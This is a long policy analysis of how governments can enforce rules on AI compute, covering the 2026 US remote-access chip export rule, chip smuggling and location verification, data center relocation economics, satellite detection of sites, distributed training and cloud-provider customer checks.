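In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to reduce its dependence on sellers' knowledge. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires sellers to get a license to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher than normal risk of diversion. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in the United States are exempt if the seller reports certain details of the sale. The rule took effect on 19 November, and BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

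Chinese-owned companies already needed a license wherever they were located, under a requirement BIS introduced in November 2023 and restated in May 2026. That requirement worked only if someone recognized that the buyer was Chinese-owned. Now a government official has to review the sale before the chips leave, even if the seller has noticed nothing wrong. The foundry due diligence rule changed the burden of proof for fabs in much the same way.

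Smugglers can respond by routing chips through a country that isn't on the new list. C4ADS traced diverted shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, but only Malaysia is listed. The Keelung indictment concerns servers in Taiwan, which isn't listed either. BIS can add countries, and it has warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip rules, which gives Vietnam and India some reason to check exports themselves. The unenforced rules that BIS repealed in November would have closed this gap by requiring licenses worldwide, but they would also have slowed sales to many honest buyers.

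The American exemption is weak for a different reason, because an American address doesn't prove that a buyer is honest. At least one of the companies that prosecutors accuse of buying chips for China was in Florida. The reporting requirement should help BIS spot unusual orders from exempt companies, if it has the staff to read the reports.

### Inspections and chips that prove where they are

Export licensees promise where chips will go, and someone has to check later that the chips are still there. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that Sun and others tampered with equipment just before a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, and that Sun then answered questions while posing as a law firm assistant. Inspectors are easy to fool if they give notice and look only at the outside of the servers.

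Random testing is much harder to defeat. If an inspector arrives unannounced, picks ten servers at random and makes each one run a demanding calculation, a customer with 1,000 dummies among its 2,000 servers has only about a 0.1 percent chance of passing. But BIS would need permission from the host government, and enough inspectors to visit many sites in many countries.

CNAS recommends software that lets an owner prove that a chip is not in China. In the usual design, a trusted computer nearby sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a digital signature that only it can produce. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than 500 kilometers away. If the trusted computer is in Singapore, a chip that replies this quickly can't be in China, whose nearest coast is well over 1,500 kilometers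 away. A slow reply doesn't establish where the chip is, because network congestion could cause the delay.

Location checks find missing chips only if there are consequences when a chip stops responding. A smuggler can disconnect a chip from the internet, and it will keep working unless the manufacturer designed it to stop. But the regulator would know within days which chips had stopped responding, and could question the company that sold them. Counting those chips would replace much of the guesswork about detection rates. Chips already in use may lack the necessary features, and a smuggler who extracted a chip's secret key could respond in its place from anywhere. Location checks also don't show who is using a chip, since a customer in China can rent one in Malaysia.

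Safety regulators could use the same system to learn where large groups of advanced chips are located, and therefore where to look for large training runs.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. The bill would require exported AI chips to have a security mechanism that can show whether someone has diverted them, within a year of becoming law. The Commerce Department could choose among facility inspections, company statements and location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The law would do little if the department relied only on company statements, because smugglers falsify them.

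The committee's version also allows "periodic" inspections. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that these need not be unannounced, so a company could move evidence before inspectors arrived. Rehman is a blogger with no legal background, but the allegations about the December 2025 inspection describe almost exactly this problem.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". They did not put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his account. Nvidia later decided to use tracking technology on its exports, which suggests that some form of tracking is practical, though its system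 may not meet the standard a law would set.

The bill was not law on 4 December 2026, but its chances had improved. It is one of three chip bills that lawmakers had been considering adding to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to add three chip bills. Another of the bills would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. The US still allows sales of the older H200 to China case by case.

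### What enforcement costs

BIS has few resources for its work. According to CNAS, its budget was $191 million in 2025, and the White House asked Congress for $313 million for 2026. About $55 million a year went to export enforcement. CNAS estimated that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from just three cases reported in the press. The new licenses for five countries will add to the agency's workload.

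More spending could pay for itself, since Applied Materials' penalty alone was larger than the agency's 2025 budget. But smugglers' profits can be high enough to outweigh the risk of a fine. If a distributor buys $100 million of servers and sells them in China at 1.5 to 2 times the price, it makes $50 million to $100 million. The maximum civil penalty, twice the value of the goods, would be $200 million. With a 25 percent chance of paying it, the expected fine is $50 million, which only cancels the profit at the low end of that range. The real chance is probably lower, because Epoch AI's detection rate includes cases that only journalists have uncovered. Smugglers also risk prison, which may deter them more than a fine, but only if they live in or travel to a country that will arrest them.

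CNAS also suggests paying people for information. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties their reports lead to. It has paid out more than $2.2 billion since 2011, which implies penalties between $7 billion and $22 billion. Senators introduced a bill in April 2025 to create a similar program for export controls. A distributor's warehouse worker or accountant may know where the servers went, and a reward would give them a reason to report it even when the distributor has reason to keep quiet.

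## Can data centers be moved out of a regulator's reach?

Data centers can't be smuggled across borders as chips can, but how easily a company can avoid a rule by locating elsewhere depends on when the rule is introduced. Before construction, the company can choose among dozens of states and countries. Afterwards, the building, power connection and permits are sunk costs.

### What it costs to leave

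Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group estimates the size of AI data centers, puts the cost of a gigawatt of computing capacity at $38 billion. Servers and network equipment cost $26 billion, and the land, building and power works cost $12 billion. At that rate, a 100-megawatt data center would need about $2.6 billion of equipment and $1.2 billion of land, building and power works.

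Suppose the building lasts 20 years and the servers last four. Ignoring interest, the building costs $60 million a year and the servers $650 million. Cheap power gives the site a $20 million annual advantage over the next best one, which is in another state. The data center's state then adopts a safety rule that the other state doesn't have.

An owner that leaves after opening has to pay for a second building. If it can sell the first for a third of its remaining value, it loses $40 million for each year of use left. The servers also sit idle for three months during the move. Because they have short useful lives, this wastes about $160 million of their value, or $8 million a year over 20 years. The last column of the table shows how much the rule must cost the owner before leaving saves money.

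| When the rule arrives | Advantage of the site | Loss on the building | Loss from idle servers | Annual cost at which leaving pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before construction | $20 million | – | – | $20 million |
| Just after opening | $20 million | $40 million | $8 million | $68 million |
| At the first server replacement | $20 million | $40 million | – | $60 million |
| When the building wears out | $20 million | – | – | $20 million |

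A rule would have to cost the owner more than three times as much to make it leave the site after construction as before. The first server replacement seems to change little because the owner in the example has nowhere else to put the new servers. If it already had an empty building with power in the second state, a rule costing just over $20 million would be enough to make it put them there. Large cloud companies have many sites, so each replacement partly reopens their choice of location. Virginia's legislative auditor, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), found in *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019) that data centers replace or upgrade their equipment every three to five years.

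New chips also tend to go where power is already available. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's site in Nebraska had 199,000 H100-equivalents in September 2026 and will have 904,000 by the third quarter of 2028. Its power for computing will rise only from 237 to 395 megawatts. At least three-quarters of the site's computing capacity in 2028 will come from chips that Google had not yet installed in 2026 and could in principle have sent elsewhere.

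### Rules that arrive after the money is spent

In the example, a government could promise to leave the data center alone, wait for it to open, and then impose a rule costing $59 million a year without driving it away. The economist Raymond Vernon called this problem the obsolescing bargain in 1971, mostly with oil and mining companies in mind. A government offers good terms to attract an investor, but the investor's bargaining power shrinks once it has spent the money.

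Investors anticipate this. If the owner saw a 50% chance of such a rule, it would expect to lose $29.5 million a year, more than the site's $20 million advantage, and would build in the other state. The first state would lose the data center even if it never adopted the rule.

Developers usually compare costs over 15 to 20 years, according to JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024). Virginia exempts data center equipment from sales tax, and a 2022 George Mason University report for the state's development agency found that developers were already worried the exemption would end in 2035. They were asking for a longer tax break, so they had reason to exaggerate, but later events suggest their worry was justified. Legislation accompanying the 2025 budget extended the exemption to 2050, and a year later lawmakers adjourned without a budget because they disagreed about the exemption, according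 to National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies*.

A foreign government can also upset the bargain. Companies were building about 3 gigawatts of data centers in Malaysia in January 2025 when the US government announced worldwide limits on AI chips. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, judged that the limits threatened the business case for some of those projects. BIS never enforced the limits, but its November 2026 rule on remote access does cover existing business. Operators already supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies must get a license within 90 days or risk losing access to American chips, according to The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries* (2026). A Thai company that built a data center for Chinese customers can't move the building, though it can look for new customers.

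A safety regulator could ease investors' fears by applying a new duty only to servers installed after a certain date. Owners would keep the terms on which they bought their existing servers, and the duty would still cover nearly all of a site's computing capacity within about five years. Five years may be too long to wait if the danger is urgent.

### Singapore's pause and Johor's boom

Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 because they used so much land, water and electricity, and began approving a limited number again in 2022. By February 2024, the Malaysian state of Johor, across a narrow strait from Singapore, had more than 1,500 megawatts of data centers running, under construction or planned, most of which had appeared in the previous three years (DC Byte, 2024). The credit rating agency Moody's attributed Malaysia's extra demand to Singapore's pause (The Star, *Moody's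 Ratings*, 2024).

The pause can't explain all of Johor's growth. Singapore had added roughly 150 megawatts a year between 2015 and 2020, according to iTnews Asia's *Singapore's new data centre rules may not fulfil local demand*. At that pace, a three-year pause would have held back about 450 megawatts, less than a third of Johor's 1,500. Some of the rest would have come anyway, because land was cheaper and demand for AI was rising everywhere. Part of Johor's total was also at an early stage, and some of that may never be built.

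Singapore had about 1,000 megawatts of data center capacity in 2021, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann's *Building Green Data Centres* (2022). The property firm JLL lists several projects that companies began before the pause and later finished, including one for Google in 2022. Singapore kept its old data centers but lost much of the new construction, and carbon prices have had a similar effect on factories.

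Singapore's pause on building data centers was much harsher than a safety duty, since no company could comply with it and still build. Its experience therefore probably overstates how many developers would leave to avoid testing or reporting. But it shows that a good substitute site can be very close. Servers in Johor can serve customers in Singapore with almost no extra delay, and Singapore's regulators have no authority over them.

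Grid capacity also limits data center construction in Ireland. EirGrid, the national grid operator, has in effect refused most new data center connections around Dublin since about 2022 and did not expect to have room before 2028. Data centers used 21 percent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2023, according to the country's statistics office. Some developers have looked for gas connections or sites outside the capital. The limit came as AI was changing where companies wanted to build across Europe, so it is hard to tell how many projects Dublin lost because of the grid.

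### How much a tax break matters

Losing a tax exemption is a better parallel to a moderately costly rule, because it raises a data center's costs without banning it. The exemptions are also very large. Virginia's exemption saved the industry $928 million in fiscal year 2023 and now costs the state $1.9 billion a year, according to Cardinal News' *A state study found that data center tax break was Virginia's 2nd best incentive* (2026).

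JLARC estimated in 2019 that the exemption was responsible for up to 90 percent of the economic activity of the data centers that used it. It calculated that the exemption was worth 21 percent of their operating costs over 20 years, then applied a scale that another researcher had developed from incentives across the country. JLARC warned that the scale did not account for other factors that affect where companies build.

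Georgia borrowed the 90 percent figure for a 2022 study of its own exemption. Justice and Shepherd (2025) re-evaluated the exemption in *Tax Incentive Evaluation*, using data on data centers in every state and accounting for competing exemptions nearby. They concluded that only 30 percent of the data center construction in Georgia was due to the exemption.

The new estimate rests on much better data, though no statistical model can include every reason for choosing a site. If Georgia's exemption were worth the same share of costs as Virginia's, the 30 percent figure would imply an elasticity of about 1.4, and the 90 percent figure about 4.3. A safety duty that added 2 percent to a data center's costs in one state would then send roughly 3 percent of new building elsewhere at the lower elasticity and 9 percent at the higher one. A national rule should have a smaller effect, because moving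 a project abroad is harder than moving it to another state.

Companies have exploited competition between states. In 2009, when Apple was leaning toward Virginia over North Carolina, North Carolina's legislature quickly passed a tax incentive worth an estimated $300 million to the company over three decades, and Apple built there. Justice and Shepherd found that between 37 and 42 states now have some kind of data center incentive. An estimate for one state's exemption therefore measures the effect of being less generous than its neighbors, and is of little use for predicting what would happen if every state withdrew its exemption at once.

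The clearest test would be for Virginia to repeal its exemption and see which companies left, though Cardinal News points out that this would be drastic.

### Moratoria in 2026

Many American governments have begun to refuse data centers. In July 2026, New York became the first state to pause new large ones. Its order suspends some state permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center moratorium*. The governor's office said the pause would last up to a year, but Jones Day's *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) notes that the order sets no such limit.

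New York will be a weak test of relocation because it had almost no large data centers to begin with (Izaguirre 2026, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*). Developers did plan to build them, and by May had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts to the state's grid. Researchers could check how many of these projects reappear in neighboring states. However, developers often make such requests in several places at once, so a withdrawn request may never have been a serious plan.

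Maine's legislature passed a pause on large data centers in 2026, and critics predicted that it would push projects into neighboring states, according to JURIST's *Maine passes first moratorium on large data centers in US* (2026). The governor vetoed the bill on 24 April, so nobody could test the prediction.

Towns and counties have gone further. By August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). By the day after the November elections, voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centers, 46 of them in favor of tighter control (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of the year. At Epoch AI's prices,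 $130 billion would buy about 3.4 gigawatts of capacity. The count doesn't show how many of the projects found another site.

Residents who oppose data centers worry mainly about electricity bills, water, noise and pollution rather than AI safety, but their opposition still affects safety regulators. Developers that lose one site may go to places with weaker oversight. As more places refuse data centers, an approved site becomes more valuable and its owner less willing to give it up.

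### Scarce power

Justice and Shepherd found that electricity is by far the most important consideration when companies choose a site and accounts for about three-quarters of a typical data center's operating expenses. Companies usually consider tax breaks only after narrowing their list of sites by natural disaster risk, existing infrastructure and power. A rule is therefore unlikely to drive a developer away from one of the few places that can supply hundreds of megawatts soon.

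Places that can power a large new data center are becoming rare. JLARC forecast in 2024 that Virginia's demand for power would double within ten years if nothing held it back, mostly because of data centers, and that building enough to meet even half of this demand would be difficult. Utilities can make large new customers wait for a connection. In December 2025 Georgia had 63 active data centers and 35 under construction, but developers had announced another 249. Some companies avoid the wait by burning gas on site, but large turbines have long waiting lists too.

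Once a company has land, power and permits, it can build a data center faster than a fab. Data centers take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to operation, according to Epoch AI data reported in GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). A country with spare power that wanted to attract developers trying to avoid a rule could therefore have a site ready within a few years.

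Access to scarce power may not keep developers in one place for long, because it produces a location rent only while other places lack it. In *The AI boom is lifting economies across Asia* (Ang 2026), Danny Quah, an economist in Singapore, calls Southeast Asia's power and resources for data centers "commodifiable" and says they would give no country a lasting advantage. For now, Southeast Asia's grids and water supplies are also holding back construction.

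### Finding data centers from space

A regulator can often find a large data center without the owner's help. Epoch AI searches satellite images for cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. It counts the cooling units and measures their fans to estimate how much heat they can remove, which indicates how much electricity the computers use. At a Google building in Omaha, this method gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

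Permits are the other main source of information about data centers. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so data centers normally need an air quality permit. The application often lists the generators, the planned buildings and the owner. A government could go further by asking utilities to report every customer above a certain load. Unlike a chip seller, a utility would usually lose nothing by reporting, because the customer would still need its electricity.

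Using these methods, Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure was between 30 and 79 percent. That is a lot for a small nonprofit working mostly from public sources. The capacity missing from the database includes many sites below 100 megawatts and sites abroad. Some Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of chips and have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

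Satellite images also leave out much of what a safety regulator needs to know. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may be inside ordinary buildings. Chips aren't visible from above, so analysts have to infer their type and number. The same study compared company announcements with images of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis and found that they did not always match. Images are therefore useful for checking companies' claims, but they can't show who is renting the chips or what they are training.

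### Training one model at many sites

A developer could try to avoid notice by splitting a training run among several small data centers. This is difficult because the chips have to keep exchanging updates to the model's weights. In ordinary training, each group of chips processes different text, calculates how the weights should change, and combines its changes with those of the other groups before the next step.

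Suppose a model has a trillion weights, each site sends one byte per weight at every exchange, and each step takes 10 seconds of computing. The table shows how much time the chips would spend idle if they stopped computing during each exchange.

| Connection between sites | Exchange after every step | Exchange after every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 89% | 2% |
| 1 gigabit per second | More than 99% | 62% |

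Training a model across distant sites becomes practical if they exchange updates less often, but their copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, which can make training less effective. Google DeepMind researchers reported in 2023 that their method, DiLoCo, matched ordinary training with 500 times less communication. They tested it with only eight groups of chips and on models far smaller than frontier models.

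Other groups have since used similar methods over the internet. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on chips on three continents. It reported that the chips were busy 83 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent when they were all in the United States. In 2026 a loose network of participants released Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights that they had trained over the internet. By the usual rule of six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text, training it took about 5 × 10²³ operations, roughly 1/200 of SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶.

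Much larger runs have also used several sites. Google trained Gemini Ultra across multiple data centers in 2023, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5. Both companies split the work because a single site did not have enough chips or power. The sites were still huge and had very fast connections between them, so splitting the work did little to hide it.

The middle of the range is more worrying. At the speed assumed earlier for smuggled chips, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take 100 days on about 29,000 H100-equivalents. At the Omaha site's current efficiency, these would draw about 35 megawatts, which is below both the size that satellite images reveal most reliably and New York's 50-megawatt threshold. At the efficiency that Epoch AI projects for Omaha in 2028, they would draw only about 13 megawatts. A developer could thus train a model that SB 53 covers in one modest building, without splitting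 the run.

Splitting a run across sites extends this to larger models. A run ten times as big would need about 350 megawatts today, which a developer could divide among eight sites of 44 megawatts each. The sites would need good connections to one another, and the buildings and equipment would cost about $13 billion at Epoch AI's prices. Few organizations could spend that much unnoticed, but the sites could be in eight countries, and each government might see only an ordinary data center. To detect the run, regulators would have to pool their records or require the developer to count all its sites together.

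## Can cloud contracts carry rules across borders?

A company can use chips that are in another country. Suppose an AI developer in Beijing rents 5,000 chips in Johor from a provider in Singapore. Its engineers upload their training data and start the run remotely. Signals take at least 45 milliseconds to travel to Johor and back, which makes no difference to a job that lasts weeks. The chips stay in the building that the seller named as their destination, so customs officers have nothing to stop. When training ends, the developer can copy the weights to its own computers in China.

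An inspector could count all the chips in Johor without learning who uses them. The cloud provider is the only party on site that knows, because it bills customers and controls their access. It could therefore report on its customers, much as Danish employers report wages, and a government with some power over the provider could apply a rule to a customer outside its territory.

### Renting instead of buying

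Until November 2026, US export controls covered selling a chip but not renting it out. BIS concluded in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to its regulations, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Exporting meant shipping hardware or handing over software, and a customer who only logs in receives neither.

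That position mattered little until October 2022, when the United States stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips. By 2023 the Chinese speech-recognition company iFlytek, already on a US blacklist, was renting Nvidia A100 chips through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. A Chinese group's Malaysian subsidiary needed a license to buy advanced chips, but it could rent them from an independent provider nearby.

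In the best-known case, news reports in March 2026 described a plan for ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud, a Singapore-based provider. Their rated performance equals that of about 82,000 H100s, or one-eighth of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. At the speed assumed earlier for other chips, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks. The arrangement needed no smuggling. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, renting had become "a path of least resistance" for companies that couldn't buy the chips.

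Banks paid for much of the construction. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*, using Bloomberg data, that loans to data center companies in the Asia-Pacific region grew from almost nothing in 2023 to more than $49 billion. Chinese tenants were one of several reasons for this growth, since the data centers also serve local businesses, social media companies and online shops.

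### What a provider can see and do

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud providers act as intermediaries between AI developers and governments. Airlines already play a similar role when they keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding to some people, as do banks when they carry out their duties to prevent money laundering. A cloud provider would protect customers' models from theft (securer), log who used how much computing power (record keeper), check customers' identities and some of what they told regulators (verifier), and cut off customers who broke the rules (enforcer).

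Providers already collect much of the information they would need, including who pays, which chips each customer uses and how hard those chips are working. Heim and colleagues conclude that this is probably enough to measure how much computing a job has consumed and to tell training from inference (running a finished model). The two look different from outside because a large training run keeps thousands of chips busy and exchanging data for weeks, while the load from inference rises and falls with the time of day as people ask questions.

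A safety regulator would want to know things like which data went into a model or whether its developer ran a particular safety test, but a cloud provider can't check these without access to the customer's code and data. One possible answer is confidential computing, in which the hardware hides a job from the provider but can produce a signed statement about which program ran. Heim and colleagues think more research could let customers prove such details without revealing anything else.

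Even the simpler checks raise privacy concerns, because several large providers compete with their customers. Google and Amazon rent chips to AI developers and also train their own models, so a developer has good reason not to let them examine its work. Billing records and total computing use reveal much less, but a rival could still infer from them that a large new model was coming. A government could reduce this problem by having the provider send these figures only to a regulator and keep them from its own AI staff. Foreign governments that use American clouds may still object to the US government receiving records about them.

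Google, Meta and SpaceX train models in data centers they own, so no outside provider measures how much computing they use. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply to companies that supply themselves, which would at least stop a developer from avoiding them by calling its computing internal. But these companies would be reporting on themselves, and the Danish tax audits found most of the evasion in self-reporting. The comparison is imperfect because large companies have auditors, but regulators would still have to check the companies' usage records themselves.

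### The rule that stayed a proposal

The United States came close to adopting part of this scheme. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI directed the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers check the identity of foreign customers and report when one trained a highly capable model. In January 2024, the department proposed know-your-customer rules that would apply only to foreign customers. Heim and colleagues recommended including domestic customers whose computing reached frontier levels, because an American developer can also build a dangerous model.

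The rules were still a proposal in December 2024, when The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) suggested that the department might revise them before the end of the year. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

Know-your-customer checks came back in narrower forms. When the government began allowing case-by-case sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in January 2026, BIS required the buyers to screen for unauthorized remote users. The Institute for Security and Technology doubts that this will work, because shell companies can hide who benefits and American officials can check little inside China. Officials can more easily check a provider in Malaysia, but the provider still has to want to know who its customers are. Banks take such checks seriously because they face large penalties for failing. TD Bank paid almost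 $2 billion for its weak controls on money laundering, according to Schneier on Security's *The Semiconductor Industry and Regulatory Compliance*.

### The November 2026 remote access rule

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 regulates cloud contracts indirectly, through the chips that providers need to fulfill them. Under the new 15 CFR 744.24 of the export regulations, a company needs a license to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data center anywhere outside the United States that supplies significant computing power to companies from certain countries. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and that one expert had never before seen a Bureau of Industry and Security rule that the bureau had not written.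 The Treasury has long run financial sanctions by making banks screen their customers, which may help explain the rule's design.

The rule covers a customer if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or any of the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China and Hong Kong. A ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore therefore counts as Chinese. The rule applies to both direct and indirect access, so a provider can't avoid it by selling through a reseller.

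The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. The threshold in H100s is

12,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 758

A provider can therefore rent out at most 758 H100s to restricted customers. The limit is lower for newer chips. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the limit is 333 of them, or about 42 servers. The reported Aolani arrangement would be about 108 times the threshold.

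The threshold measures capacity, so it doesn't depend on how long the customer keeps the chips. On 758 H100s, at the speed assumed before, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than ten years. A run of 10²⁵, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, would take just over a year, and one of 10²⁴ about 39 days. Chinese companies can therefore rent enough computing for research and small models, but not enough from any one provider for frontier training. At a hypothetical price of $2.50 per chip per hour, renting 758 H100s would cost about $17 million a year, so few ordinary businesses will come near the limit.

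Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold applies across linked data centers, meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Five linked sites that each rent 400 H100s to Chinese customers would count as one site with 2,000. The firm advises providers to consider separating the computing they supply to restricted customers from the rest.

Three further provisions decide how much the rule achieves in practice:

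- Sellers must check who owns the data center and who its customers are. If a foreign data center will not or cannot disclose its ownership, the rule presumes that the seller knew about the prohibited use, Faisal reports. As with the foundry due diligence rule, ignorance no longer helps the seller.
- A data center that takes on restricted customers after its chips arrive also needs a license. This applies even to an owner that had no part in the original sale.
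- The 90 days that the Bureau of Industry and Security allows data centers already serving such customers above the threshold end on 17 February 2027.

BIS will review license applications case by case, so a license is possible. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier deployments contestable, which suggests that providers may challenge them in court.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or suggest products, which BIS argues do not pose the same threat to national security. For ByteDance, whose main business depends on recommending videos, the exemption could be very large. Providers also have to find out what a customer's chips are doing, a problem that Heim and colleagues discussed only in theory. A provider can probably tell a frontier training run from a recommender that is serving users. Telling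 a recommender from a chatbot that runs all day would be harder, since both respond to a changing stream of requests and the customer has an incentive to describe its work as recommendations.

### Chips inside the United States and the Remote Access Security Act

The license requirement applies only when chips go to data centers abroad. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies can still build data centers in the United States and use them from China. A Chinese developer that loses its servers in Johor might therefore be able to rent some in Ohio. That move would give American authorities more power over the activity than they have now, because they can inspect a building in Ohio and summon its owner. But it would undermine an export control meant to deny Chinese developers computing power.

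The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, would address this gap. It would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over the internet or through cloud services, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. BIS could then restrict the rental itself, without waiting for a provider to need more chips. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (Wise, 2026) advises companies to expect customer verification and records of individual transactions. Senators from both parties back a matching bill, but the Senate had not passed it by early December.

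### How lenders and suppliers responded

Most of the early responses came from companies the rule doesn't address directly. Within two weeks, banks and funds had slowed or paused four loans to data center operators with Chinese customers.

| Borrower | Loan | Chinese customer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres | $6.6 billion | ByteDance | Banks delayed bringing in other lenders and sought stricter compliance terms |
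| Aolani | $480 million | ByteDance | Several banks began reassessing the loan |
| Digital Halo | $372 million | Alibaba | One bank declined the loan |
| GMI Cloud | $300 million | Tencent (expected) | A private credit fund stepped back |

The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026) reports that lenders have begun to inspect borrowers' customer lists and to require US export licenses before releasing money for chips. They worry that a borrower without a license, or without its main Chinese tenant, would be unable to repay. For Bridge's loan, Citigroup and JPMorgan wrote a clause that makes the borrower responsible for complying with export controls and could let lenders declare a default if it doesn't. Singapore loan bankers expect financing for AI chips in Southeast Asia to slow by 6 to 12 months, Faisal reports.

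Hardware suppliers became cautious too. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there they couldn't deliver servers already on order. Some operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips. The four loans in the table total about $7.8 billion, but Faisal wrote in late November that nobody had reported a cancellation. Some of the delay comes from the license requirement for sales to five countries, which affects even buyers with no Chinese customers.

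Host governments have mostly cooperated. On 24 November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia's investment authority then told data center operators not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them services. American companies were the largest foreign investors in Malaysia in the first nine months of 2026, with about 60 billion ringgit, compared with about 38 billion from China. BIS has also threatened import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. Mustaffa quotes an unnamed former project manager who thinks that up to half of the data center capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia may never be built. That is one person's guess, though operators did reserve a lot of power for Chinese clients.

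This is strong evidence that an American rule can reach contracts between an Asian provider and a Chinese customer, at least for a few weeks. It is much weaker evidence about safety duties. A lender worries because a refused license would remove the borrower's main tenant, whereas a testing or reporting duty would leave the tenant in place and add a modest cost.

### When providers would rather not know

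A provider that turns away a Chinese customer loses revenue, as a fab or chip seller does. The threat of losing future chips gives it a reason to refuse, and that reason is stronger the more it earns from other customers. Suppose a large provider earns $30 million a year from a customer it suspects of being Chinese-owned and $300 million from everyone else. If getting caught would cost it the whole $330 million, it should refuse the customer unless the chance of getting caught is below about 9 percent. A small provider facing the same penalty that earns $270 million from such a customer and $60 million from others would gain on average by keeping the customer, even if the chance of getting caught were 80 percent.

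The example exaggerates the threat to both providers, because installed chips keep earning money for several years after a provider loses access to new ones. Still, companies like Amazon and Microsoft have much more to lose than any single customer is worth, while some new providers in Southeast Asia exist largely to serve Chinese tenants. Lenders can put pressure on the second group, because a provider that borrowed most of the cost of its chips can't ignore a bank that may declare a default.

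### Splitting and disguising contracts

A customer can also keep each contract below the threshold. A run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days takes about 29,000 H100-equivalents, so a Chinese developer could spread it over 39 unconnected data centers with fewer than 759 each. The sites would exchange weight updates only occasionally, using methods for training over slow connections. The developer would have to manage 39 contracts and accept a less efficient run, and nobody has tried a run of this scale across so many sites. BIS might argue that the shared run links the sites, but it would first have to know about all of them. Each provider would see only its own small customer, so regulators would need records from every provider, including records of customers below the threshold.

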